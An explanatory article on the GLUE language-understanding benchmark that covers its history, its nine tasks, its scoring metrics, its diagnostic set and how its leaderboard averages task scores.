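# The GLUE benchmark: its nine tasks, its leaderboard and its limits on test submissions

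## How language understanding was tested before 2018

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) is a benchmark for computer models of English, a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare their systems. Wang, Singh and colleagues at New York University, the University of Washington and the AI company DeepMind introduced it in April 2018 in the paper *GLUE*. It has nine tasks, in which a model judges one sentence or a pair of sentences, for instance whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. A model's GLUE score is the average of its nine task scores, and a public website ranks models by that average. About fifteen months after the release, the best models had passed the human baseline.

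Most of the ingredients were older than GLUE: the datasets, the metrics, and the habit of ranking models on examples kept back from training.

### Training, development and test sets

The models that GLUE tests learn from labelled examples, which are sentences paired with the correct answer. A model can memorise these examples, so good results on them prove little. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) tested several classifiers, including one that predicted how two sentences relate in meaning mainly from the words and word pairs in them. It was right on 99.7% of the examples it had learned from and on 78.2% of new ones.

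Only the second number helps predict how the model will perform in future use. Researchers estimate it by splitting a dataset into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the development set (also called the "dev set" or "validation set") to choose between versions of the model, such as versions trained for different lengths of time. They use the test set to compute the final score.

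It is less obvious why the development set can't supply the final score too, given that the model never learned from it. The trouble comes from the choosing. Suppose someone trains twenty versions of a model, each of which would get exactly 80% right on an endless supply of examples, and compares them on a development set of 400. Chance alone scatters the twenty scores around 80% with a standard deviation of two points. If the versions err independently, the best of them will score just under 84% on average. It is no better than the other nineteen, and on fresh examples it drops back to 80%. (Real versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it.)

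Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, observed this on an artificial problem for which they could calculate the true error. They drew a thousand samples of 64 points each. On each sample, they adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its estimated error, using each quarter of the sample in turn as the development set. Averaged over the samples, the estimated error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the later adjustments fitted chance features of the sample. On standard datasets, they found that the effect was often about as large as the difference between rival learning algorithms, which can make rankings based on such scores unreliable.

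Organisers of machine learning contests let competitors use the training set however they like and rank them on a separate test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), such contests began as an aid to funding decisions and have since become the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models. A test set becomes a less reliable measure of performance on new data once people use its scores to choose between models, so GLUE's website limits how many test submissions it will score.

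### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Because labelled text is expensive and unlabelled text is nearly free, researchers in 2018 were learning to build most of a model's knowledge of language from unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the form of this method that soon became standard, using a Google model of the same name that appeared six months after GLUE. In pre-training, BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The training program picked 15% of the word pieces, hid most of those, and had the model predict the originals from the context on both sides. Fine-tuning then trains all the pre-trained parameters further on labelled examples of one task, along with a small new output layer. In the larger BERT, this layer added 1,024 weights for each possible answer to the existing 340 million parameters, and fine-tuning took at most an hour on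 one of Google's machine learning processors. An alternative, which Devlin and colleagues call feature-based, feeds the output of a pre-trained model such as ELMo (also from 2018) into a separate network designed for the task.

### Natural language inference

Four of GLUE's nine tasks are versions of natural language inference (NLI). The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Bowman and colleagues gave the people who wrote their examples the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so that pair is neutral.

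Natural language inference (NLI) is attractive as a test because it involves little besides understanding language. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that translation and dialogue require a model to understand language and also to solve another hard problem, such as producing fluent output, so failures are hard to interpret. In NLI, the model only has to choose one of three labels, but the correct choice can depend on quantifiers, tense, what a pronoun refers to, or the difference between believing something and knowing it.

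The labels depend on conventions, though. A premise about a boat sinking in the Pacific and a hypothesis about a boat sinking in the Atlantic contradict each other only if both describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by asking writers for alternative captions to a single photograph, so that both sentences describe one scene. They then collected five labels each for about 57,000 pairs. At least three annotators agreed on 98% of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. Some of the disagreement is carelessness and some is probably real uncertainty about what follows from what, so 100% accuracy is not a sensible target on data like this.

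The older inference datasets, from a series of contests called Recognizing Textual Entailment, were also far too small to train a neural network from scratch, with fewer than a thousand examples each. The 2015 corpus had 570,000 pairs, and the one Williams and colleagues built had 433,000, from ten genres of speech and writing. They also kept each premise in only one part of the split, so that a model would not be trained on half of a test question.

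### The metrics

GLUE uses five metrics. Three of them apply to tasks with two possible answers, of which researchers call one "positive" and the other "negative". Every prediction then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP) and true negatives (TN), which are correct, false positives (FP), where the model wrongly answered "positive", and false negatives (FN), where it wrongly answered "negative". Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it works just as well with three or more labels:

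$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

The F1 score combines precision, $TP/(TP+FP)$, with recall, $TP/(TP+FN)$. Precision is the share of the model's "positive" answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

True negatives appear nowhere in this formula. They do appear in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (every answer wrong) to 1 (every answer right):

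$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The choice between them matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, give an example with 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones. Their imaginary classifier recognises 90 of the sick patients but labels all nine healthy people as sick, so TP = 90, FN = 1, FP = 9 and TN = 0. The first row below gives the scores they report, and the other two rows follow from the same formulas.

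| | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier, with "sick" as positive | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| The same answers, with "healthy" as positive | 0.90 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Answering "sick" every time | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0 |

The classifier can't tell a healthy person from a sick one, yet its accuracy is 90% and its F1 is higher still. The Matthews correlation is about zero, which is the right verdict. F1 also collapses from 0.95 to 0 when the two labels swap names, although not a single prediction has changed. The bottom row is the majority-class baseline, the score obtained by always giving the most frequent answer, and on accuracy it beats the classifier. (Strictly, the Matthews formula gives 0/0 there. Chicco and Jurman justify the value 0 by replacing the empty cells with a tiny number and letting it shrink.)

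One GLUE task has this problem in a milder form. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected 10,657 sentences from the linguistics literature, of which 70.5% are acceptable English. A model that accepts every sentence is therefore 70.5% accurate but has a Matthews correlation of 0, which is why they used Matthews. When five linguistics PhD students judged 200 of the sentences, they agreed with the official labels 86.1% of the time on average, but their average Matthews correlation was only 0.697. GLUE multiplies its metrics by 100, so a score of 70 on this task is roughly what an expert gets, not 70% accuracy. The metric is still used for such data, and *QFrCoLA* (2025), a corpus of acceptability judgments for Quebec French, comes with both accuracy and Matthews scores.

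The remaining two metrics are for a task in which the answer is a number, namely how similar two sentences are in meaning. Write $x_i$ for the human rating of pair $i$, $y_i$ for the model's prediction, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the two averages. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the predictions lie on a rising straight line against the ratings. The Matthews correlation is the same formula applied to labels that take only two values. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks: sort the ratings and the predictions, replace each value by its place in the order, and apply the formula to the places. Without ties this simplifies to

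$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$ and $n$ is the number of pairs. If the human ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model predicts 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, the order is perfect and Spearman is 1, while the one exaggerated value pulls Pearson down to 0.89. Neither metric registers a model whose predictions are all one point too high.

### SentEval, decaNLP and what GLUE's authors wanted

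Before 2018, researchers mostly built a separate model for each task. A sentiment classifier and an inference model had different designs and training data, and researchers could infer little about one from a good result for the other. Wang and colleagues objected that human understanding of language isn't limited to one task, and that models designed for a single task struggled with text unlike their training data.

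One line of work did aim at generality, by trying to turn any sentence into a list of numbers, a sentence vector, that would be useful for many purposes. By 2017 researchers had a customary set of tests for such vectors, and *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017) used twelve of them. But research groups prepared the data differently and trained different classifiers on the vectors, which could change the results when datasets were small. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) packaged the tests into a common toolkit. The user supplies a function that maps sentences to vectors. For most tasks SentEval then trains a simple classifier on those vectors without changing them, either a logistic regression or a network with one hidden layer. For a pair of sentences with vectors $u$ and $v$, an inference classifier receives $u$, $v$,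 their absolute difference and their elementwise product.

The general vectors scored lower than specialised models on most of the tasks. Conneau and Kiela list a best score of 88.4 for the vectors on sorting questions by type, against 96.1 for the best specialised model. On the sentiment of film reviews, the scores were 84.6 and 89.5. The vectors scored higher on one inference dataset, with 86.3 against 84.5.

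SentEval's design also excluded models that compare two sentences word by word, because each sentence had to be compressed separately. Such comparison, usually through a mechanism called attention, was behind the best results in translation, question answering and inference. In baseline tests by Williams and colleagues on examples from familiar genres, a network that made a separate vector for each sentence reached 66.9% accuracy, and one that aligned the words of the two sentences reached 72.3%. The two networks differed in other ways too, so alignment may not account for the whole gap. Wang and colleagues also criticized SentEval's choice of tasks, because many were closely related to sentiment analysis and others were so nearly solved that they no longer separated good models from bad.

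*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018), released in June 2018, two months after the first version of GLUE, made a more radical proposal. It recast ten tasks, among them translation, summarisation and writing database queries, as question answering. The model receives a text and a question such as "What is the translation from English to German?" and must produce the answer. The benchmark, decaNLP, adds up ten metrics into a score between 0 and 1,000. The best jointly trained network scored 572 on the development sets, while ten networks of the same design, each trained on a single task, scored 586 in total, so joint training did not improve the overall score. It raised the score for extracting kinds of relation absent from training from 15.6 to 34.7, but lowered the translation score from 25.5 to 13.7.

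Wang and colleagues considered decaNLP more ambitious than GLUE but less immediately practical, because it rewarded progress towards recasting all of language processing as question answering. They also wrote that decaNLP lacked a leaderboard like GLUE's, although McCann and colleagues had announced one in the decaNLP paper.

GLUE placed fewer restrictions on models, which only had to accept a sentence or a pair of sentences and return a prediction. They could use any architecture, including ones based on sentence vectors or attention and ones not yet invented. The organisers built the nine tasks entirely from existing datasets, because they believed the field had already implicitly agreed that these were hard and interesting. They adapted some of the datasets to the sentence-pair format. They also deliberately included training sets of different sizes, from 634 examples to 393,000.

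GLUE included tasks with little training data to favor models that use shared knowledge. The rules allowed entrants to train nine unrelated models from scratch, but Wang and colleagues expected the scarce data to make that approach uncompetitive eventually. A few thousand examples are too few to learn English from, so a model that does well on a small task must draw on knowledge from the other tasks or from pre-training.

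## The nine tasks and the diagnostic set, as released in 2018

Two of GLUE's nine tasks are about single sentences, three are about how close two sentences are in meaning, and four are versions of natural language inference. The sizes in the table come from GLUE's dataset card on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data. The data catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, has the same figures.

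| Task | What the model decides | Metric | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | Matthews | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is favourable | accuracy | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 |
| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | accuracy and F1 | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | Pearson and Spearman | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 |
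| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | accuracy and F1 | 363,846 | 40,430 | 390,965 |
| MNLI | entailment, contradiction or neutral | accuracy | 392,702 | 9,815 + 9,832 | 9,796 + 9,847 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | accuracy | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 |
| RTE | entailment or not | accuracy | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | entailment or not, after replacing a pronoun | accuracy | 635 | 71 | 146 |

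QQP and MNLI supply 80% of all the training examples, although each task counts for a ninth of the GLUE score. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues listed no development sets for MRPC, QQP, RTE and WNLI, and set aside a tenth of the training data as a substitute. The development sets now distributed for those four tasks are also a tenth of the original training data.

(Some figures in the papers differ from the card's. The largest discrepancy is in STS-B, for which the papers give 7,000 training pairs, roughly the card's training and development sets added together.)

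### CoLA and SST-2

Warstadt and colleagues assembled CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, from sentences in the linguistics literature. The model classifies one string of words at a time as acceptable or unacceptable English. "Our friends won't buy this analysis, let alone the next one we propose" is acceptable. An unacceptable string can look very similar, such as "Our friends won't buys this analysis." The labels are the judgments linguists published with their examples, often to show where a rule of grammar stops applying.

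Wang and colleagues included CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, because such judgments are the main evidence in linguistic theory. A model that predicted them reliably could bear on an old dispute about how much grammar people learn from what they hear and how much is innate. Some of the development and test sentences come from the same publications as the training sentences and the rest from others, but GLUE reports one score for both kinds.

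CoLA is scored by the Matthews correlation because about 70% of its sentences are acceptable. The models of early 2018 did poorly on this metric. Two of the sentence-vector baselines that Wang and colleagues tried, including one that averaged the vectors of the words in a sentence, scored 0.0, no better than accepting every sentence.

SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews with human ratings of how favourable they are. GLUE uses only two labels, positive and negative, in roughly equal numbers, and the metric is accuracy. The dataset's documentation describes the labels as sentence-level, but one training example, labelled negative, is the fragment "hide new secretions from the parental units". This is probably because the treebank's annotators rated the phrases inside each sentence as well as the whole, which also helps to explain why there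 are 67,349 training examples. SST-2 was the easiest of the nine tasks for the early models, and a baseline network trained on this task alone correctly labelled 90.2% of the test set.

### MRPC, QQP and STS-B

For the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), a program extracted pairs of sentences from online news, and annotators marked whether the two were equivalent in meaning. In the first sentence of one pair marked "equivalent", a man called Amrozi "accused his brother, whom he called 'the witness', of deliberately distorting his evidence." The second sentence repeats the accusation but opens with "Referring to him as only 'the witness'". The annotators evidently tolerated small differences, since the first sentence has nothing that corresponds to "only".

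In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are equivalent. A model that always answers "equivalent" therefore has an accuracy of 68%, and its F1 is

$$\frac{2\times 0.68}{2\times 0.68+0.32}=0.81$$

One of Wang and colleagues' baselines, a network trained on MRPC alone, had an accuracy of 68.8% and an F1 of 80.2. A model can get an F1 of 80 on MRPC without using the content of the sentences.

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is about a hundred times larger. Quora, a website where users answer each other's questions, released pairs of questions labeled as duplicates or not. In one pair labeled "not duplicate", the first question starts "How is the life of a math student?" and the second is about how much preparation an exam requires. Most pairs are harder to judge than this one. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured a human baseline by paying people to do the GLUE tasks, and struggled to write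 short instructions for QQP that matched the labels in the data.

In the training data, 37% of the pairs are duplicates. In the final version of the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues noted that the test labels are distributed differently. The test labels are hidden, but a model's published accuracy and F1 together put limits on the share of duplicates among them. Write every count as a share of the test set, and let $w = FP + FN$ be the share of wrong answers. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives

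$$TP = \frac{F_1\, w}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

According to Nangia and Bowman, the larger BERT model had an accuracy of 89.3% and an F1 of 72.1 on the QQP test set. It therefore misclassified 10.7% of the question pairs, and the F1 score implies that it correctly labelled 13.8% of all pairs as duplicates. Any duplicates it missed are among the 10.7%, so duplicates must make up between 14% and 25% of the test set, well below 37%.

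This matters because F1 depends on how common the positive answer is. Suppose a model recognises 85% of duplicates and mistakes 12% of the other pairs for duplicates. If 37% of the pairs are duplicates, its accuracy is 87% and its F1 is 83. If 20% are duplicates, its accuracy is still 87%, but its F1 is 73. F1 is lower because there are more non-duplicates, so false positives make up a larger share of the pairs the model labels as duplicates, even though it is just as good at telling the two apart.

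The GLUE baselines show the same pattern. A network with attention and ELMo vectors, trained jointly on all the tasks, had an F1 of 79.6 on the development set. A network of the same design had an F1 of 63.3 on the test set, while accuracy stayed near 84%. Most of the drop in F1 probably comes from the change in labels rather than from overfitting the development set.

The Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B) is the only task in which the answer is a number. Its sentence pairs, first used in a series of annual contests, come from news headlines, video and image captions, and inference datasets. Annotators rated how similar the sentences in each pair were, giving the top rating of 5 to "A plane is taking off" and "An air plane is taking off". Wang and colleagues give the bottom of the scale as 1, but the stored labels go down to 0. This doesn't affect scores, because the Pearson and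 Spearman correlations both ignore a constant shift.

### MNLI and RTE

MNLI is the ten-genre corpus that Williams and colleagues built. They took the premises from existing speech and writing and hired workers to write the hypotheses. One premise is "Conceptually cream skimming has two basic dimensions - product and geography." The hypothesis is "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work." The label is neutral because cream skimming can have those two dimensions even if something else makes it work. A model that relied on shared words would probably answer "entailment". The three labels are about equally common, and the metric is accuracy.

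MNLI has two development sets and two test sets. The "matched" sets contain the genres that appear in training, and the "mismatched" sets contain other genres. Scores on the two test sets were similar, even though many language models did badly on text unlike their training data. Wang and colleagues' joint baseline scored 75.6% on the matched test set and 75.9% on the mismatched one, and BERT scored 86.7% and 85.9%. This may be because the workers wrote all the hypotheses under similar instructions, so only the premises really changed genre. Wang and colleagues also recommended Bowman and colleagues' 2015 corpus as extra training data for MNLI, though it isn't part of the benchmark.

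RTE covers nearly the same problem with less than a hundredth of the training data. It merges the datasets from the first, second, third and fifth Recognizing Textual Entailment contests. The fourth dataset is not public, and the sixth and seventh contests had a different format. The text comes mostly from news. Some contests used three labels and others two, so Wang and colleagues combined "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "not entailment". The two final labels are roughly balanced, and the metric is accuracy.

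In one training pair, the premise is the headline "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" and the hypothesis is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq". Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but the answer is "not entailment".

The four datasets differ in how consistently annotators labelled them. Agreement between annotators was 80% in the first contest and 97% in the fifth, according to the organisers' figures that Nangia and Bowman collected.

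Comparing RTE with MNLI gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of training data lowers a model's accuracy. People did about equally well on both, scoring 93.6% on RTE and 92.0% on matched MNLI. BERT, fine-tuned on each task separately, scored 70.1% on RTE and 86.7% on MNLI, even though guessing is easier on RTE, which has two labels to MNLI's three. A variant of BERT that learned from several GLUE tasks together scored 85.1% on RTE. Nangia and Bowman suggest that it benefited from MNLI's training set, which is the kind of sharing between tasks that GLUE's organisers had hoped to encourage.

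### QNLI and its construction from SQuAD

GLUE's organisers had to convert the remaining two tasks from other formats into sentence pairs with inference labels. QNLI (Question-answering NLI) comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), for which annotators wrote questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. In SQuAD, a model has to find the words in the paragraph that answer each question.

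Wang and colleagues turned this into a decision about sentence pairs as follows:

1. They paired each question with every sentence of its paragraph. One of these sentences contains the answer.
2. They represented the question and each sentence by the average of their word vectors. The vectors were GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers computed so that words with similar uses get similar lists. They then measured how similar each sentence was to the question.
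3. They kept all the cases in which the most similar sentence was not the one with the answer. They added an equal number of cases in which the answer sentence was the most similar but another sentence came a close second.
4. They labelled a pair "entailment" if the sentence contains the answer, and "not entailment" otherwise.

The third step is meant to stop models from relying on word overlap, since in an ordinary paragraph the sentence that answers a question tends to repeat the question's words. After the selection, choosing the most similar sentence is right for only half of the questions. One training pair has the question "When did the third Digimon series begin?" and a long sentence about how the series *Digimon Tamers* is darker than the seasons before it. The sentence is on the right subject but gives no date, so the label is "not entailment". The labels are balanced, and the metric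 is accuracy.

The converted task is easier than SQuAD in that the model doesn't have to pick out the exact words of the answer, but harder in that it can't assume an answer is present. Calling the relation "entailment" also stretches the term, because a question can't follow from a sentence. Wang and colleagues defended the conversion by citing earlier arguments that many language tasks reduce to textual entailment.

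The first release of QNLI had about 108,000 training pairs. Wang and colleagues later acknowledged that researchers could solve it as an easier task than the one intended, and they replaced it with the version in the table. The easier task was probably ranking. If a question comes with one sentence that contains the answer and one that doesn't, a model can choose the better of the two without judging either sentence on its own. At least one team on the leaderboard treated QNLI as a ranking problem.

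The revision did not make the task harder for models that judged each pair separately. Nangia and Bowman report that the larger BERT gained 1.6 points on the new test set and the smaller one 0.5 points. Their human baseline of 91.2% comes from the original test set, so comparing it with later model scores is slightly unfair to the humans.

### WNLI and its construction from pronoun puzzles

WNLI, or Winograd NLI, comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a collection of puzzles about pronouns. One puzzle reads, "I stuck a pin through a carrot. When I pulled the pin out ..." "It" could grammatically refer to either the pin or the carrot, and the reader needs to know something about pins and carrots to choose. Each puzzle is designed so that swapping one word or phrase changes the answer. If "left" replaces "had", for example, "it" is more naturally the pin. Since the two versions share almost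 all their words, statistics about which words tend to occur together are of little use.

Wang and colleagues converted each puzzle by keeping the original text as the premise and writing one hypothesis for each candidate, with the candidate in place of the pronoun. The puzzle above yields "The carrot had a hole", labelled "entailment", and "The pin had a hole", labelled "not entailment".

This slightly relaxes the original challenge, in which a model has to choose one candidate. In WNLI it judges each candidate separately, so it can reject both the pin and the carrot and still get one of the two examples right. A WNLI score therefore can't be converted into a score on the original puzzles.

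WNLI's 146 test examples come from new puzzles based on fiction, which the Winograd Schema Challenge's creators shared privately. The training set is balanced, but 65% of the test examples have the label "not entailment", probably because some of the new puzzles have more than two candidates, only one of which can be right. A model that always answers "not entailment" scores 65.1%, and for a long time leaderboard entrants could do no better. People scored 95.9% in Nangia and Bowman's tests, so the examples are sound.

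A model that has memorised its training examples will do worse on the development set than one that guesses, because the two sets share sentences and the shared sentences tend to have opposite labels. This can happen in two ways. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the paper on GLUE's successor, points to shared premises. Suppose the training set contains the carrot passage with "The carrot had a hole", labelled "entailment", and the development set contains the same passage with "The pin had a hole". A model that has memorised the label "entailment" for the carrot passage will get the second example wrong.

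Wang and colleagues note in the data's documentation that two examples can also share a hypothesis. In the invented sentence "Ann envies Beth because she is rich," "she" is Beth. If "although" replaces "because", "she" is Ann. The hypothesis "Beth is rich" follows from the first version but not the second, so a model that remembers only the hypothesis and its label from one version will give the wrong answer on the other.

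The cause seems to be the way the organisers made the development set, which is a tenth of the 706 original training examples. If the organisers drew that tenth at random, example by example, then for any development example, each other example from the same puzzle had a 90% chance of staying in the training set. Splitting by whole puzzles would have avoided the problem. For SuperGLUE's version of the task, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues made sure that no sentence appears in more than one part of the split.

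One of the GLUE baselines, a network trained jointly on all nine tasks, got 9.9% on the WNLI development set, which is 7 right answers out of 71. Random guessing would get 35 or 36 right on average, with a standard deviation of about four, so bad luck can't explain the result. The network had learned a pattern in the sentences that led it to the wrong answers. Reversing all its answers would have raised the score to 90.1%, even though the network didn't understand the pronouns.

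Seven other baselines scored 56.3%, or 40 out of 71, almost certainly by giving the same answer every time. This makes the development set useless for choosing between versions of a model, because the version with the highest WNLI score will tend to be one that has learned nothing from the training set. The test set doesn't have this problem, because its puzzles are new. Later entrants made progress on the test set by changing the form of the task and adding training data.

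### The diagnostic set

Wang and colleagues could not rule out superficial strategies for solving some of the nine tasks, so they wrote a separate set of inference examples by hand to show which features of language a model handles. This diagnostic set has no training examples, so users run the model they trained for MNLI on it and upload the answers with their other predictions. The result appears on the website but doesn't count towards the GLUE score.

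The organisers based the diagnostic set on the categories of FraCaS, an older inference test, and added word meaning, common sense and knowledge of the world. They searched for sentences that involved one of these phenomena, or would after a small edit. They made 100 sentence pairs from each of four sources (news articles, the discussion site Reddit, Wikipedia and papers on computational linguistics) and invented another 150. The second sentence of a pair usually differs from the first by only a few words, so a high overlap is weak evidence about the label.

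Each sentence pair in the diagnostic set is labelled twice, once with each sentence as the premise, so 550 pairs gave 1,100 examples, though the released file has 1,104. The two directions often have different labels. One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The first doesn't entail the second, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. The second entails the first, because someone who has seen no hummingbirds has seen none at rest. Of the labels, 42% are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction.

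Every example has one or more of 33 tags, which are divided into four groups. An example can have tags from several groups, so the counts below add up to more than the number of examples.

| Group | Examples | An inference of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics (word meaning) | 368 | "I did not recognize that X" entails X, but "I believe that X" does not |
| Predicate-argument structure (how the parts of a sentence fit together) | 424 | A violinist who is also a skilled surgeon need not be skilled at the violin |
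| Logic | 364 | "I have a pet squirrel" entails "I have a pet", but "I have no pet squirrels" does not entail "I have no pets" |
| Knowledge and common sense | 284 | Offering up a Tesla roadster entails offering up a car |

With three unequally common labels, accuracy would reward a model for favouring "entailment". Wang and colleagues chose a metric called $R_3$, which extends the Matthews correlation to three classes. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $p_k$ the share of its answers that are label $k$, and $t_k$ the share of examples for which label $k$ is correct. Then

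$$R_3=\frac{a-\sum_k p_k t_k}{\sqrt{\left(1-\sum_k p_k^2\right)\left(1-\sum_k t_k^2\right)}}$$

The sum in the numerator is the expected accuracy of a model that ignores the sentences but gives each label as often as the model being scored. $R_3$ is therefore 0 for random guessing, whatever the mix of labels, and 1 for perfect answers.

One of the baselines, a network with attention, shows how far the two metrics can diverge. It was right on 53% of the diagnostic examples. It answered "entailment" 65% of the time, "contradiction" 16% and "neutral" 19%, so unrelated guesses in those proportions would be right 38% of the time. The formula then gives an $R_3$ of 0.27, which is the value in the paper and was the highest among the first baselines. (Wang and colleagues multiply it by 100, as they do with the other metrics.)

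The organisers also checked whether a model could beat chance on their examples without reading the premise. This is a known problem with inference data, because paid workers who write hypotheses to fit a given label leave traces of it in the wording, for example by using "not" for contradictions. Wang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on hypotheses alone, one from the 2015 corpus of Bowman and colleagues and one from MNLI, and tested them on the diagnostic set. The classifiers were right 32.7% and 36.4% of the time, respectively, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels at random and below the 42% for always answering "entailment".

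So any cues the classifiers had learned from the two large corpora did not help on the diagnostic examples. The check doesn't rule out other shortcuts, and it wouldn't detect a cue in the diagnostic hypotheses that is absent from both corpora. That seems a minor worry, because the organisers used every sentence as both a premise and a hypothesis and had no need to write hypotheses for a particular label.

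Six researchers in language processing labelled a random sample to test whether people agree on the answers. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their average $R_3$ against the official labels was 0.80, so even specialists disagreed with some of the labels. A model that scored much above 0.80 would match the organisers' judgment more closely than the six researchers did.

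Wang and colleagues offered the diagnostic set as a tool for analysis rather than as a benchmark. They had picked the examples to cover certain phenomena, so the mixture doesn't reflect how often those phenomena occur in real text. A different choice of examples would have produced different overall scores. For the same reason, they advised against comparing one model's scores across categories. A model that scores higher on sentence structure than on logic may just have been given easier examples of sentence structure. They recommended comparing different models on the same category and reading the individual mistakes.

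## The leaderboard of 2018: hidden labels, one average and two submissions a day

GLUE's organisers published the test sentences without their labels. To get a score, a user runs a model on those sentences on their own hardware and uploads the predictions to GLUE's website, which compares them with the hidden labels. Wang and colleagues took this arrangement from contests at language-processing conferences and from Kaggle and CodaLab, two websites that host machine learning competitions. Most of those contests had a single task, whereas a GLUE submission has to cover all nine.

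Going by the sizes in the dataset card, each submission has 425,205 predictions for the nine tasks, 92% of them for QQP. It also has 1,104 predictions for the diagnostic set, which Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues describe as a compulsory part of every submission.

The user gets back an overall score, a score for each task and a breakdown of the diagnostic results. These become public only if the user chooses to publish them. Each public entry also includes a short description of the model and its number of parameters, but a reader can't tell how many unpublished attempts came before it.

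### From thirteen numbers to one

MRPC, STS-B, QQP and MNLI each have two results, and the other five tasks have one. The website first averages the two numbers within a task and then averages the nine task scores, with equal weights. If $s_t$ is the score on task $t$,

$$\text{GLUE score}=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=1}^{9}s_t$$

The strongest baseline in the final version of the GLUE paper, from February 2019, works out as follows.

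| Task | Reported results | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| MRPC | 78.0 and 84.4 | 81.2 |
| STS-B | 74.2 and 72.3 | 73.25 |
| QQP | 84.3 and 63.1 | 73.7 |
| MNLI | 74.1 and 74.5 | 74.3 |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Sum | | 630.25 |
| Sum divided by nine | | 70.0 |

Averaging all thirteen numbers directly would give a different score, 71.7, because the four tasks with two numbers would count double.

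With equal weights, the 146 test examples of WNLI count as much as the 390,965 of QQP. In designing SuperGLUE, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues kept this rule and gave a modest reason for it, which is that they had no fair criterion for weighting the tasks differently. (How the averaging affects comparisons between models is a separate problem.)

A model that ignored the sentences and always gave the most common answer would have a GLUE score of roughly 40, so a score of 70 is about halfway between that baseline and a perfect score. The model would get 0 on CoLA and, counting a constant prediction as uncorrelated, 0 on STS-B. It would get about 50 each on SST-2, QNLI and RTE, about 33 on MNLI and 65.1 on WNLI. On MRPC, the average of accuracy and F1 would be about 75. On QQP it would be about 40, because always answering "not duplicate" gives a high accuracy but an F1 of 0.

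### The launch baselines

Nangia and Bowman give 70.0 as the score at GLUE's launch, but the best baseline in the first version of the GLUE paper scored 69.0. A model of the same design reached 70.0 in the final version. Its CoLA score rose from 18.9 to 33.6, which raised the average by 1.6 points, while the other eight tasks together lowered it by 0.6.

The model is a BiLSTM with attention and ELMo. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sentence word by word, updating a list of numbers at each step. A BiLSTM combines an LSTM that runs forwards with one that runs backwards, so the vector it produces for each word depends on the words on both sides. ELMo supplies the word vectors that the BiLSTM takes as input.

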